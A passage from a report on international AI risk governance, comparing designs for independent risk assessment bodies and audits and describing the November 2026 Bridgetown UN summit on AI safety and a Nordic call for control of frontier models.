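| Scientific society | NeurIPS | Undecided; industry already helps to fund the conference | Nobody, so probably published evidence only | Scientists and policymakers | Governments editing the text | Ties to industry; little to say about extreme risks |
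| Separate reports | Probably governments for the broad report and scientists for the narrow one | Probably governments, at least for the broad report | Probably companies, by choice | Governments and the public | One slow report trying to serve every purpose | The same few experts working on both |
| More government involvement | Governments | Probably member governments | Probably companies, unless a law compels them | Member governments | Officials ignoring outside advice | Deleted findings and deadlock |
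| Professional audits | Probably companies, choosing from accredited auditors | Companies, unless an alternative emerges | Companies | Directors, executives and some regulators in full; the public in part | Reliance on what companies publish | Payment by the company under review; redactions |
| Comparison of risk models | Probably the body's host or funders | Probably foundations or governments | Probably companies, by choice | Probably policymakers and researchers | Estimates that hide their assumptions | Shared blind spots |

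The most common weakness of these designs is that they rely on companies' consent. Of the measures proposed, only a law that compels disclosure would let experts into a company that refused them. The designs could be combined. For example, auditors could supply evidence to teams that build risk models, and a scientific society could set the standards that auditors apply.

### The Bridgetown summit

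A UN summit in November 2026 gave supporters of all these designs an opportunity, but no money or legal authority. The UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reported that Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight". Speaking to journalists at the end of the summit, he asked governments to "begin discussions" on a framework, which would be much easier than developing one within a year.

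allAfrica lists what he wanted the framework to include, such as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He also hoped for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). A body that compared risk models could contribute to both.

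Governments did not agree to any of this in Bridgetown, and the organisers had never planned to negotiate an outcome. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the proposed framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation. The summit did issue the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

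Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* called the hosts' closing statement a political appeal without firm financial commitments. Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity seeks about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the statement names no donors. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

The summit's other requests were also voluntary. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips. Xinhua reported that Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. This would address one of the largest gaps in outsiders' knowledge if companies had to report near misses that harmed nobody outside the company.

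The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement that Norway and Finland launched in September, is more specific about evaluation. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with "sufficient access to assess risks". It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. By the eve of the Bridgetown summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed. The leaders of the United States, China and the United Kingdom were not among the first signatories.

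Neither appeal says who would choose or pay the evaluators, and "sufficient access" could mean anything from a week with selected records to working inside the company. The evaluators' open letter on minimum conditions, published three days before the Nordic statement, gives one definition. The assurance levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues give another. A government without its own testers could use these levels by requiring a Level 2 audit of any model it buys.

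Small countries would benefit most from such a rule, because few can check a model themselves. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Mottley thinks models should be sold only on the condition that buyers can cut them off in an emergency. A government could also make access to the full audit report a condition. Otherwise, countries like Barbados would probably have to rely on the redacted version.

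The UN panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, and the discussions in Bridgetown left them out too. Guterres steps down at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.
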